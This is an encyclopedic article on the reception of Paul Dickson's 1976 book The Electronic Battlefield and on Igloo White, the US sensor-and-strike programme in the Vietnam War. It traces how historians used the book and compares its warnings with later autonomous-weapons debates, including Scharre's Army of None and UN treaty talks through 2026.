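# Reception and legacy of Paul Dickson's The Electronic Battlefield in autonomous-weapons debates

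## What the book described and what it warned of

*The Electronic Battlefield* is a 1976 book by the American journalist Paul Dickson about the sensors, computers and pilotless aircraft that the United States built for the Vietnam War. Indiana University Press published it a year after the war ended, and FoxAcre Press reissued it in 2012, when drone strikes had made its subject current again. By 1970 "electronic battlefield" was a common name for the US programme to find and strike an enemy through networked sensors, computers and remotely directed weapons. People now cite that programme as a forerunner in debates over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

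Dickson reported for the trade publisher McGraw-Hill before going freelance in 1968, and his first book was *Think Tanks* (1971). According to the biographical note for the 2012 edition of *The Electronic Battlefield*, the Fund for Investigative Journalism gave him a grant to help get certain Pentagon files declassified.

The book began as a magazine essay, "The Electronic Battlefield: Wiring Down the War", which Dickson wrote with John Rothchild for the *Washington Monthly* of May 1971. The University of Oregon's student newspaper, the Oregon Daily Emerald (1972), printed what appears to be the later part of the essay on 28 January. The page carries no byline, so the attribution is an inference, but the latest event the text dates is a Senate hearing of November 1970, which suggests it was written before 1972. If the attribution is right, the page shows what Dickson thought about the subject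 five years before the book.

### How Igloo White worked

The most elaborate part of the programme was Igloo White, which used air-dropped sensors to detect traffic on the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos and direct air strikes against it. It began as half of a larger barrier against infiltration from North Vietnam, which the Jason group, scientists who advised the Pentagon, worked out in 1966. That September the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, ordered the military to develop one. The plan called for a fortified strip across Vietnam below the border zone and a field of sensors and mines in Laos. Builders cleared about 13 kilometres of the strip before fighting stopped them in 1967, but the air-supported half of the plan continued.

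Operation Igloo White ran from 1967 to 1973, though writers date it either 1967–72 or 1968–73, partly because the military kept renaming it. The sensor system went into operation over Laos on 1 December 1967 under the name Muscle Shoals, was first used in combat at the siege of Khe Sanh early in 1968, and became Igloo White that summer. The bombing campaign that depended on the sensors wound down in 1972, but the operation continued until February 1973.

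*Igloo White* (Caine, 1970), a secret history for the Air Force, described in detail how the system worked. A committee at the Infiltration Surveillance Center, the computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, met daily to decide where to place strings of three to six sensors along roads and near suspected truck parks. F-4 jets dropped the sensors from 500 to 2,000 feet and photographed the ground at the moment of release. Staff at the centre used the pictures to locate each sensor to within 40 to 60 metres. Some sensors buried themselves and picked up tremors, while others hung in the trees and picked up sound.

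Machines did the next part. A passing truck set off a sensor, which radioed its identity code to an EC-121 aircraft circling at 16,000 to 18,000 feet, and equipment on board relayed the code to Nakhon Phanom automatically. (The aircraft also carried operators who could read the signals themselves when it flew too far from the centre.)

At the centre, tremor signals went straight into an IBM 360/65 computer. Sound went first to human listeners, who typed in what they thought they had heard, using T for truck, A for aircraft or V for voices. The computer combined the two, updated a screen every minute and printed a sheet every five minutes showing how often each sensor had fired in the previous forty minutes. A person then read the sheet. If sensors fired one after another along a string, the order and timing gave a convoy's direction and speed, and the length of the burst gave some idea of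 its size.

From November 1969, a small team on a balcony in the control room could turn these readings into immediate strikes. A fighter pilot and an intelligence officer sat at two screens and discussed whether a set of signals was a real target. If they were unsure, they could ask a listener to check the audio. Once satisfied, they called up a map on which a "worm" moved down the road at the speed the computer had calculated for the trucks. The map also showed when the trucks would reach strike points that planners had chosen in advance. In Caine's example, the officers conclude that a truck will reach point Echo at 36 minutes past the hour and call the strike for that time. Jets found the point by LORAN, a radio navigation system, and generally dropped cluster bombs over a strip about 3,000 feet long, reaching about 1,100 feet to either side of the target.

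Accounts differ on the last step, the air strike. In Constant's extract from *The Closed World*, Paul Edwards's history of Cold War computing, the aircraft's computers steer it to a "box" on the map, the centre's computers can release the bombs, and the pilot may only watch. Edwards added that in most cases no American saw the target. Caine did not mention the centre's computer releasing the bombs, and described the team passing corrections to the aircraft so that it could drop them long or short. According to *Cost and Effectiveness of Electronic Sensor and Surveillance Systems*, a 1971 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, forward air controllers normally flew to the target first to confirm it by eye.

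These accounts may describe different raids. The LORAN jets, unlike a controller in a light aircraft, did not need clear weather. Nobody had observed the results of 64 percent of the fast jets' strikes up to mid-January 1970. Computer release is best taken as something the system could do, according to Edwards, rather than something it did routinely.

Igloo White's main function was not to direct immediate strikes on targets its sensors detected. According to Caine, the system directly helped to locate in real time slightly more than 20 percent of the targets attacked during the campaign of November 1968 to April 1969. Much of the rest of its output went into traffic estimates and lists of suspected truck parks for later bombing. How much any of this slowed the flow of supplies to the war in the South is still disputed.

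Igloo White was not an autonomous weapon by the definition above. Machines sensed, relayed, counted and extrapolated, but people picked the sites, judged the signals and called the strikes. The closest it came to a weapon that attacked on its own was an old technology, the small mines that aircraft scattered among the sensors to keep the North Vietnamese from tampering with them. But most of what Dickson feared follows from the fact that the officers on the balcony knew their target only as a number on a sheet and a shape on a map.

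### Westmoreland's speech and Proxmire's questions

General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam while the barrier was being planned, had doubts about it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White*, he called the plan "a noble idea" but "highly theoretical", and objected in his memoirs that no fence works without men to cover it by fire. He was more enthusiastic about combining sensors with mobile firepower. In October 1969, by then Army chief of staff, he told the Association of the United States Army that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield". In *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he foresaw battlefields under round-the-clock surveillance, where data links, computers and automated fire control would locate and target an enemy almost instantly. He was confident that Americans would applaud whatever could "replace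 wherever possible the man with the machine".

Critics seized on that last phrase. Dickson printed the whole speech as an appendix to his book, and Kirkus Reviews (1976) called it the book's "biggest nightmare". The full speech puts less emphasis on automation than its reputation suggests. Westmoreland wanted a system that would help the commander make decisions, and he expected a continuing need for skilled soldiers and mobile forces. He mainly argued that an army that always knows where its enemy is does not need large numbers of troops to find him and pin him down.

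According to the essay in the *Emerald*, most members of Congress had not heard of the programme in January 1970, when more than 800 defence contractors attended a briefing on it and the organisers turned away over twice as many for lack of room. In July Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin raised it on the Senate floor, asking what it cost, whether it would draw the country into more guerrilla wars, whether anyone would use the sensors at home, and what they had achieved in Asia. Senator Barry Goldwater complained that Proxmire had revealed a secret, although Proxmire had worked from trade and military magazines. Goldwater then praised the equipment.

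Three days of closed hearings followed, on 18, 19 and 24 November 1970, and the Senate Armed Services Committee published the record in 1971 as *Investigation into electronic battlefield program*. Howard Cannon chaired a subcommittee of three, with Goldwater and Daniel Inouye, and officers laid sensors out on the table for them. The essay treated the event as a toy demonstration but picked out one telling exchange, in which a staff investigator asked a Major Hudson about false alarms and learned that the phrase had been replaced by "non targetable activation".

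Proxmire said the programme had cost over $2 billion so far, but John Stennis, who chaired the full committee, said it had cost no more than $1.685 billion. The subcommittee found that Congress had appropriated $3.25 billion, not all of which had been spent. *Business Week* put the eventual cost at $20 billion. The Army dismissed that estimate as "without credence" but did not supply one of its own.

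Proxmire had also asked the GAO to look into the cost. Its auditors arrived at about $1.6 billion for fiscal years 1967 to 1971, but they counted only the sensors, related equipment and associated munitions that one Pentagon office, the Defense Communications Planning Group, had developed for Southeast Asia. They left out the Army's new battlefield computer systems, night-vision devices and the pay of the troops involved. The dispute over cost was therefore largely about what to count as part of the electronic battlefield.

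### The seven warnings

The *Emerald* essay is a satire, and its writers often put a danger as a mock advantage. Stated plainly, its warnings come to seven.

1. Sensors cannot tell soldiers from civilians. The writers took this from Proxmire, who had said that sensors "cannot discriminate between soldiers and women and children" and that whole villages might die as a result. The military half conceded it. Major General John Deane told the subcommittee that the only way he knew to identify an enemy by sensor was to overhear him talking, and that commanders in doubt would hold their fire. The Daily Nebraskan (1972), drawing on a report by the research group NARMIC, credited Deane with a blunter version: the devices could not distinguish a squad of troops from a group of woodcutters. The GAO noted that the military used sensors mainly where it took any movement at all as a sign of hostile activity,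 which disposes of the problem by assumption.

2. A programming error, a malfunction or an unrecognised surrender could kill the wrong people. Here the examples are the writers' own: a mistake in a program wipes out a neutral village, an automated gun system does not register a white flag because "someone forgot to tell it", and a faulty sensor calls down a strike on American technicians. They thought most of these dangers lay with the fully automated battlefield still to come, and that Igloo White already ran some of them.

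3. Nobody can be held responsible. The writers asked whether My Lai, the village where American soldiers massacred civilians in 1968, could have been the work of sensors and drone helicopters. In such a case, they argued, no one would be able to tell who had died or why the computer had ordered the bombs.

4. A war watched from afar loses its political cost. With soldiers and public alike following the fighting on television, the essay runs, a government could "win a war while withdrawing the troops". Its most savage passage has a portable command post touring shopping centres at weekends, so that citizens can listen to a man walking through the jungle and order the strike that kills him.

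5. A programme scattered across many budgets escapes Congress. The essay points to the lack of a line item, a prime contractor, a public timetable and a central project office. On the last point its writers were wrong, or at least too sweeping, because the Planning Group was such an office. But the GAO also found that the group's money sat in the budgets of the separate services and moved only on the group's authority, an arrangement that would hide a programme from a senator reading any one of those budgets.

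6. The technology will spread to borders, homes and other countries. Some of this was report and not prophecy. The Border Patrol already had sensors on the Mexican frontier, as the GAO confirmed, and *Electronics* magazine had reported others under the White House lawn. South Vietnamese divisions had their own sensor units, and the Pentagon was designing a system for South Korea. The GAO, for its part, expected little use by police at home, because the devices were bulky and expensive.

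7. Military money for artificial intelligence will end in weapons. The Pentagon was paying for robots at the Stanford Research Institute and MIT. One could pick out wooden blocks and kick them over, and the other could tell faces apart. The writers' whole argument was that the Department of Defense was "not spending money on these projects for nothing". It is the thinnest of the seven, an inference from who paid the bills.

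*The Electronic Battlefield* (Dickson, 1976) covers more ground than the essay, with 244 pages and a twelve-page bibliography. Kirkus Reviews listed the book's subjects as including laser guidance, improved "bomblets" and remotely piloted vehicles, the 1970s name for drones flown by a person at a distance. The reviewer also mentioned Proxmire's complaint about the budget and put the fourth warning in constitutional terms, saying that remote control widens the hostilities an administration can undertake without risking American lives or needing Congress to declare war. The review is fair evidence that the fourth and fifth warnings carried over into the book, but the evidence for the other five comes from the essay.

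The *Emerald* page contains no call for a ban, a treaty, or a rule about who must approve a strike. The closest it comes to a remedy is the writers' sympathy for Proxmire's questions, in which he asked the Pentagon to tell Congress what it was building and what it cost.

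## How reviewers and historians have read the book

Kirkus Reviews, covering the book on its publication in May 1976, said Dickson had brought together "some important and horrifying material" but called his treatment "no model of care or penetration". The reviewer found him less "savvy" and less comprehensive than James Canan, a veteran military reporter whose *The Superwarriors* had come out the year before. The reviewer made these criticisms despite sharing Dickson's worry about undeclared wars and considering the new weapons "dreadful fantasias" that were "unhappily here to stay".

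In its last issue of the year, Air University Review (1976), the US Air Force's professional journal, listed the book without comment among those it had received. The list had headings for air power and military affairs, but the editors put Dickson under "Aviation: Tales, Techniques, and Technology", apparently because they took it for a book about equipment. *Worldview*, the Carnegie Council's magazine on ethics and foreign affairs, published a review, *The Electronic Battlefield by Paul Dickson* (1977). A short trade review like the one in Kirkus is weak evidence of what people who knew the subject thought of the book.

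### What critics had written before 1976

The Kirkus reviewer fairly used the word "assemble" to describe what Dickson had done, because critics of the war had already published most of his warnings. The closest precedent is *The Air War in Indochina* (1972), a study by antiwar scholars at Cornell University, edited by Raphael Littauer and Norman Uphoff. The geographer Derek Gregory, in *Lines of descent*, a 2011 essay on the history of bombing, quotes the version that *Harper's Magazine* printed in June 1972. He presents its warnings as though they were about the drones then flying over Afghanistan before giving the date.

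The Cornell study described a man in an air-conditioned trailer, perhaps hundreds of miles from the fighting, who judges "target signatures" that resemble people no more than board-game tokens do. It concluded that isolating the soldier from the target weakens normal inhibitions about killing, and that a public whose own soldiers are out of danger has less need to face what its government does abroad. It predicted that automation would carry this further, until machines fought the signatures "with no human beings involved on either side".

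Dickson's fourth warning, that a war watched from afar is no longer politically damaging, makes a similar point. The Cornell argument is better because it separates the effect of distance on the person firing from its effect on voters. The satirical essay that Dickson wrote with John Rothchild combines the two, since the shoppers at the travelling command post both fire the weapons and vote. The Cornell prediction about machines is also better supported than the seventh warning, because it extrapolated from a system that already reduced people to signals, while the essay had inferred future weapons from the Pentagon's spending on laboratory robots.

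Dickson's essay with Rothchild appeared thirteen months before the *Harper's* article, so he did not borrow from it. But Proxmire had already raised the subject in the Senate in July 1970, and that same year Noam Chomsky's *At War in Asia* reported a Pentagon official's vision of "the instrumentation of the entire battlefield". Senator Mike Gravel quoted Chomsky's book in October 1971 when he spoke of turning Vietnam into "an automated murder machine".

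Predictions of pilotless war were common too. Gregory cites a *New Scientist* article of August 1972 in which Robert Barkan predicted that, within two years, pilots would fly bombers from television screens hundreds of miles away. *Scorched Atmospheres*, by another geographer, Ian Shaw (2016), quotes *The New York Times* in 1975 on wars between armies that might see each other only "as blips on an oscilloscope". A newspaper reader could have met the main ideas of Dickson's book before it came out. The book added a larger body of material and documents, collected in one place with a bibliography.

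### What later scholars took from it

The historian of computing Paul Edwards relied on the book most heavily, in *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace* (1995). He opened a chapter on computers and American culture with six paragraphs on Igloo White, ending with a single citation to pages 83–97 of Dickson and pages 396–399 of James William Gibson's *The Perfect War* (1986). Gibson wrote about "technowar", his term for running the Vietnam War as a business with output to measure. Because Edwards cited the two books together, readers cannot tell from his chapter which book supplied which fact.

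Edwards interpreted the facts in his own way. He treated Igloo White as a small model of the whole American approach to Vietnam, in which distant commanders acted on an abstract picture of events, justified their actions with statistics, and reported successes that outsiders could not find. A year later he retold the story in *The Closed World* as part of a larger argument about computers and Cold War politics. His argument does not depend on Dickson having been right about autonomous machines.

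Some details in Edwards's account look doubtful. He called the Infiltration Surveillance Center the largest building in Southeast Asia, but Shaw, drawing on the Air Force historian Bernard Nalty, puts it at 20,000 square feet, about a third of an American football field. Edwards also said the operation cost nearly $1 billion a year from 1967 to 1972, while the GAO had counted a total of about $1.6 billion over five fiscal years. The GAO left a good deal out, and Edwards may have included the bombing itself, but he did not say so.

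Edwards wrote that the centre's computers could release the bombs, which Caine did not mention. This detail matters more to anyone who treats Igloo White as an ancestor of autonomous weapons. The claim probably comes partly from a sentence of Dickson's that Shaw quotes. Dickson wrote that the pilot sometimes would "not even push the button that dropped the bombs", because the release was automatic and came at a moment "selected by the computer".

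The words Shaw quotes do not make clear which computer Dickson meant. If he meant the one on the aircraft, the automation was an aiming aid of a kind bombers had carried since the Second World War, and Dickson and Caine do not conflict. If he meant the one in Thailand, the system came closer to a weapon that attacks by itself, although officers had still chosen the target. Edwards may have had stronger evidence in Gibson, but Dickson's sentence alone is not enough to support citing Igloo White as a case of computers dropping bombs without human authorization.

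Gregory used Dickson mainly for what people had said at the time. For how the sensors, aircraft and computers fitted together, he cited later work, including histories that the Air Force published. In one passage he took from Dickson, the officer responsible for the system explained that the sensors were "listening – not viewing – devices" and could not locate a truck precisely enough for an aimed bomb. Aircraft therefore covered the whole zone with area weapons. Gregory needed this evidence to argue that the bombing was indiscriminate because the network provided no picture of its targets, and that adding a camera later made it possible to aim at individuals.

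Gregory also drew on Dickson, and on a 1971 article by the journalist George Weiss, for a scene from the Senate hearings that shows how close the technology already was to live viewing. The subcommittee listened to a recording of men talking in a truck park and gears grinding, and then of jets, bombs and anti-aircraft fire. Gregory cited the appendix to Dickson's book for Westmoreland's speech.

Two of Gregory's quotations come from the 1971 essay, not the book. In one, Dickson and Rothchild joke that a television picture would solve the problem "that some men must go and fight while others watch on television". The *Oregon Daily Emerald* page has much the same joke, which makes it more likely that the page reprints their essay. In the other quotation, they imagine the Pentagon wiring the whole planet into a jungle that kills anyone who strays from "the straight line from home to office to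 store".

Gregory compared that second passage with the Obama administration's position that its authority to use lethal force extended beyond "hot" battlefields. He added that drones would suit such a war particularly well if they became fully automatic. His comparison concerns where a state claims the right to kill. He did not use the line about straight paths as a forecast of signature strikes, which are attacks on unidentified people whose behaviour fits a pattern, though a reader could easily take it that way.

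Gregory did not fully accept the 1970s argument either. He thought it was a mistake to turn distance into "a moral absolute", and asked whether a drone crew in Nevada, 7,000 miles from its target, feels any more remote from it than a B-52 crew did five miles above South Vietnam. Drone crews watch people on the ground for hours, and military lawyers advise on strikes. The Cornell authors had foreseen neither practice. Gregory doubted, however, that either protects civilians as well as the military claims.

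Elish (2018) raises a different objection in *24/7*, a dissertation based on fourteen months of fieldwork among people involved in Air Force drone operations. Its history of drones includes a section on Vietnam's electronic battlefield, but it disputes most writers' view that Americans hardly notice the wars they are fighting because those wars are far away. Elish argues that much of the work is done inside the United States, and that people overlook it because it is hidden or merely ordinary. If that is right, the fourth warning identified a real effect but gave too much weight to one cause.

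### The 2012 reissue

When FoxAcre Press reissued the book, it marketed it on its connection with drones. The synopsis, as printed by Blackwell's, first covers aircraft that act on commands from "half a world away", satellite imagery, computers as both weapons and targets, and the question of whether operators can tell terrorists from "a group assembling for a wedding". It then presents the book as the "classic account" of how all this began, and mentions Vietnam only in its ninth and last sentence.

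In 1976 Dickson was describing current programmes and plans, which readers could still ask their representatives to stop. The promotional synopsis presents the same material as a prehistory. It calls technological advance in the military "unstoppable", which is odd because Dickson had sympathised with a senator's attempt to question it. It also omits Congress and the budget, and so leaves out Dickson's fifth warning.

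Gregory's essay made the connection before the publisher reissued the book, and it cites the 1976 edition. Shaw, writing four years after the reissue, cites the new edition as his general reference when he introduces the electronic battlefield. His article treats the programme as one of four ways the United States tried to control a hostile environment in Vietnam. The others were the destruction of forests and farmland, the Phoenix Program, which hunted the insurgents' political organisers, and drone reconnaissance.

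Besides the sentence about the bomb release, Shaw took from Dickson a quotation from Eric Herter, a veteran who in 1972 called the system "an automated electronic and mechanical death machine". Herter's description is good evidence of how an opponent of the war saw Igloo White, but poor evidence of how automatic the system was. Shaw took his main idea about the episode from Gibson, who had observed that the staff's name for a target was "target signature". Gregory quotes the same observation. In their articles, Shaw and Gregory both draw more of their interpretation from Gibson than from Dickson.

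Shaw and Gregory disagree about what drone warfare inherited from Vietnam. Shaw traces the "pattern of life" analysis behind the CIA's strikes in Pakistan to the analysts who plotted sensor signals at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Gregory finds an early form of it in the pilots of slow Bird Dog aircraft, who flew over the same villages until they knew how many people should be in the rice fields and could spot a change. Gregory's match is closer, because the pilots compared what they saw with a picture of ordinary life, however crude, while the analysts at Nakhon Phanom had no such picture and mostly counted trucks.

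### The 35,000 trucks

Edwards wrote that, according to Air Force officials, Igloo White had destroyed more than 35,000 trucks, each carrying about 10,000 pounds of supplies. He contrasted this with a 1971 Senate report, according to which the Air Force's claimed kills for the previous year greatly exceeded the number of trucks that the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. Edwards cites Dickson and Gibson jointly for both the official claim and its rebuttal, so his readers get them second-hand at best.

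The two figures do not settle the matter because they measure different things. The 35,000 figure is undated and appears to be a total for the whole operation, while the Senate's comparison covers one year. A country that imports trucks can also lose more in a year than it owns on any one day, and the embassy's figure was an estimate. The rebuttal is a strong reason to distrust the Air Force's count, but it does not prove how far off the count was.

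Caine's history gives other reasons to distrust the truck count. Most of the fast jets' strikes up to early 1970 had no observed result, and much of any total therefore had to be inferred. The sensors also helped locate only about a fifth of the 1968–69 targets in real time. If the figure of 35,000 trucks covers the whole bombing campaign, as seems likely, then Igloo White did not destroy that many even by the Air Force's own count. Edwards also reported that daytime reconnaissance flights rarely found the wrecks.

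Taken at face value, the claim amounts to about 175,000 short tons of supplies. Edwards pointed out that North Vietnam could still mount a major offensive with tanks and artillery in 1972. That shows the bombing did not cut the trail, but it doesn't show how many more supplies would have arrived without the bombing, which is what defenders of the campaign care about.

Not all of those defenders relied on truck counts. Air University Review (1978) summarised a 1977 article by Colonel Herman Gilster, an Air Force analyst, as arguing that bombing supply lines was "far from dead" as a doctrine, although its effectiveness depended on the kind of war. That conclusion could hold even if the truck count were badly inflated. In 1997 Richard Greeley, who had worked on placing the sensors along the trail in 1967 and 1968, published his view that the programme was ineffective. He had been closer to it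 than Dickson was, but his service there came before the centre began directing immediate strikes in late 1969.

People were still arguing about the system 35 years after the operation ended. Seymour Deitchman, whom Gregory counts among its architects, published a history of it in the *Journal of Military History* in July 2008. Ralph Hitchens wrote in to criticise the sensor programme, and Deitchman defended it in the October issue. On the last page of his article, according to Gregory, Deitchman acknowledged the risk of hitting "misidentified targets", a milder version of the first of Dickson's warnings. This is his one known concession, and it carries more weight because he had a stake in the work.

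None of this makes the figure of 35,000 trucks reliable. It is safe to cite only as a claim that the Air Force released and that other American officials doubted at the time.

### Whether later histories have replaced it

Later histories have largely replaced Dickson as a source on how Igloo White worked. In 1995, Edwards could still rely on him for the whole story. Gregory and Shaw, writing after the Air Force and Deitchman had published their own accounts, took most of their operational facts from those. Three scholars are a small sample, but the change is to be expected once official records opened. The historian Edwin Moïse's bibliography on the technology of the war, kept at Clemson University and last revised in August 2025, lists Dickson without comment among dozens of other works. Moïse comments on only some of the books he lists, so the lack of comment does not indicate his opinion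 of the book.

Gregory and Shaw still draw on Dickson for the testimony of an officer explaining why he used area weapons and a veteran denouncing the machine. Official historians have less reason to preserve criticism like the veteran's. Researchers no longer need the book for what Westmoreland and the senators said, though, because the full speech and the record of the hearings are available elsewhere.

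## The book compared with Army of None and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

Paul Scharre fought in Afghanistan and then led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. His 2018 book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None*, does not name Dickson in its notes or index, and the index has no entry for Igloo White or the electronic battlefield. Its only entry for the Vietnam War refers to the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964. The index could have omitted a passing mention, but Scharre clearly did not build on Dickson's book.

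Some names from the Igloo White story appear in *Army of None* in other contexts. Robert McNamara, who ordered the barrier, appears in connection with the firebombing of Japan and the Cuban missile crisis, and the Jason group, which worked out the barrier in 1966, as the source of a 2017 report on artificial intelligence. Scharre's prehistory of autonomous weapons runs from the Gatling gun through German homing torpedoes to modern anti-ship and anti-radar missiles. He may have left Igloo White out because its cluster bombs could not steer themselves to a target, as most of these torpedoes and missiles do.

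The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched in London in April 2013. One of its founders, Human Rights Watch, had made the case for a ban in *Losing Humanity*, a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic and published in November 2012. FoxAcre reissued Dickson's book that year, but it is unclear whether Human Rights Watch or the clinic knew it. Similar arguments would not show that they did, because Proxmire and the Cornell scholars had made most of the same points before 1976, and anyone who starts from the laws of war will reach several of them independently.

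The campaign has a clearer precursor in the movement against land mines, through which Jody Williams, one of the campaign's best-known advocates, first became known. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), also cites the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as proof that bans can work. Igloo White's aircraft dropped both kinds of weapon, which links the program to the history of those bans, though not through Dickson's book.

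### Igloo White by Scharre's definition

Scharre's definition covers the whole chain from sensor to munition, including the search for a target, the decision whether to attack it, and the attack itself. He classifies weapons by what people do in that chain. With a semiautonomous weapon such as the Harpoon missile, a person chooses the enemy ship and the missile guides itself there. The Aegis air defence system on US warships also has a supervised mode, in which the machine selects targets and fires while a person watches and can stop it.

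A fully autonomous weapon completes the chain without anyone's approval. Scharre's main example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that can circle for two and a half hours while searching for enemy radars to destroy. The American HARM missile also homes in on radars, but it stays in the air for only about four and a half minutes. That is too short to search for a target, so someone needs to have one in mind before launching it.

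By this definition, Igloo White was semiautonomous at most. Machines did much of the searching, but people decided whether to call each strike, and if a computer released the bombs, it did so after that decision. Only the small mines among the sensors could go off without a further human decision.

The definition does not cover how little the officers knew about their targets, but a principle that Scharre proposes near the end of his book does. He suggests that the laws of war require a person to judge that an attack is lawful, to have specific information about the target and its surroundings, and to use a weapon whose freedom to act is limited in time, space, targets and means. The officers at Nakhon Phanom exercised judgement, and each strike had a set time and place, but they had too little specific information about the targets and their surroundings.

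Scharre's opening story suggests why the information a person has matters as much as the person's presence. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it odd that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five. He called the ground radar operators, who saw no missiles, and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. If he had had only the satellite screen, his presence would have been a much weaker safeguard.

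### Arguments common to both periods

Dickson and Rothchild warned in their 1971 essay about machines killing the wrong people by mistake, because sensors could not tell soldiers from civilians. Later critics could also cite a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which set out in detail the duty to distinguish between the two. Scharre adds a case in which making that distinction correctly is not enough. In 2004 a girl of five or six walked around his team's hiding place in Afghanistan with two goats, reporting the team's position to the Taliban by radio. Her conduct made her a lawful target, but none of the soldiers suggested shooting her. Scharre thinks a machine programmed to kill lawful targets would have attacked her.

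The usual reply is that human soldiers often do worse. Machines do not get angry, tired or vengeful, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would stop a robot from attacking unlawfully. Arkin told Scharre that if such robots worked, there would be a "moral imperative" to use them. Scharre also contrasts the saturation bombing of the Second World War with guided bombs accurate to within five feet, and notes that Human Rights Watch itself condemned the use of unguided rockets in Ukraine in 2014.

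This is a strong reply to the area bombing that Igloo White relied on. But even with better aim, the officers would not have known whom they were aiming at. Some opponents also object to automated killing no matter how accurate it becomes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2013 that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter".

The 1971 essay did little more than ask who would be responsible for a massacre by machine. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch made a full legal argument about responsibility in *Mind the Gap* (2015), which Scharre discusses. She considers it neither fair nor legally viable to convict a commander for machine actions the commander could not have foreseen, and pointless to punish the machine. Civil claims would probably fail too, because American law protects the military from lawsuits over its choice of weapons, its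 wartime combat and its acts abroad, and gives similar protection to contractors that build to government specifications.

Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and lawyer, answered in a 2016 paper subtitled "Much Ado About Nothing?" that autonomous weapons were not the issue. He has a point, since the legal protections Docherty lists also cover ordinary bombs. People were in control when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the victims' redress was $61.8 million from the US government. But an autonomous weapon could also carry out an attack that nobody ordered, which is a harder case.

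The argument that such weapons make war easier to start has changed least. Scharre supports it by citing *How Just Could a Robot War Be?*, a paper by the philosopher Peter Asaro, who thinks autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for using force. The argument does not really depend on autonomy, because a remotely piloted drone keeps its owner's soldiers just as safe. The 1971 essay was about American leaders and their voters, while Scharre raises the point in a chapter on stability between rival states.

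Keeping soldiers alive is still a good thing in itself. In 1969 Westmoreland hoped to replace men with machines, and Scharre finds a similar hope in Richard Gatling, whose gun let four men do the work of a hundred. Gatling thought it would save lives by shrinking armies. The machine guns that followed helped to kill 20,000 British soldiers in one day at the Somme in 1916. This history is a reason not to judge a weapon by the number of soldiers it was meant to replace, though it does not prove that drones will kill more people than they save.

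### What is new since 1976

The automated gun in the 1971 essay ignores a white flag, but a programmer could fix that by adding a rule. Scharre's chapters on machine learning describe a problem that is harder to fix, because neural networks learn from examples and store what they learn as millions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules.

Researchers have found that tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network misidentify it. In one experiment Scharre describes, a group tried to generate recognisable pictures but got meaningless patterns, which a network still labelled with high confidence. An enemy could look for such weaknesses, and the weapon's owner might not know they existed. Scharre cites the 2017 Jason report, among other sources, on why such networks are hard to trust in military use.

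Speed is another difference. The computer at Nakhon Phanom updated its screen once a minute, which left the officers time to talk. Scharre takes his examples of faster accidents from the stock market. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital made 4 million trades and lost about $440 million in less than an hour. The firm had not installed a switch to shut it off. After the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging, regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading. No regulator could impose a similar pause on two armies, and Scharre fears a "flash war", in which weapons react to one another faster than people can intervene.

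Such a war needs two sides with similar weapons. In Laos, only the Americans had the sensors and computers. The 1971 essay warned that the technology would spread, but not that an equal enemy would get it. By 2018, according to Scharre, at least thirty countries had defensive weapons that could fire under human supervision, and Israel had sold the Harpy to five countries, including China. Each side may automate further because it fears that the other will. Bob Work, the US deputy defense secretary, asked in 2016 how America should respond if its rivals' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

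### Congress, the Pentagon and a treaty

The closest the 1971 essay came to a remedy was disclosure to Congress. Congress later limited automation itself, which Dickson and Rothchild had not asked it to do. A defence law for 1988 and 1989 barred funds for missile defences that could fire on missiles early in their flight without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nothing connects the law to Dickson, but Scharre quotes it in a note.

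The Pentagon policy that Scharre helped to write in 2012 does not ban autonomous weapons, but requires three senior officials to approve the development of one. In his book he doubts that a complete ban would hold, and considers narrower measures, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, or "rules of the road" for their use. He also sees merit in an agreed principle on human judgement like the one described above. He admits that it would not specify which weapons states may have, but other rules of war, such as proportionality, are also open to interpretation and still useful.

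Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, wants a binding treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Its central standard is meaningful human control, which means that a person must have real understanding of and power over each use of force. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), published in August, called on states to open negotiations that November.

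States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty restricting particular kinds of weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the first three years consisted of informal meetings. A review conference in 2016 set up a formal group of government experts. The next review conference, in 2021, issued an instruction to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" but no mandate to negotiate a treaty, an outcome Stop Killer Robots called shockingly inadequate.

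The experts made more progress under a three-year mandate that began in 2024. Their chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft text in December 2025. It called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as ThePrint reported. At the start of the March 2026 session, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom counted over 40 states ready to negotiate from the draft, and by the end it counted over 70. The group of experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

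The November 2026 review conference still failed to open treaty negotiations. Halfway through, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate one within a year. But the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, and Russia objected.

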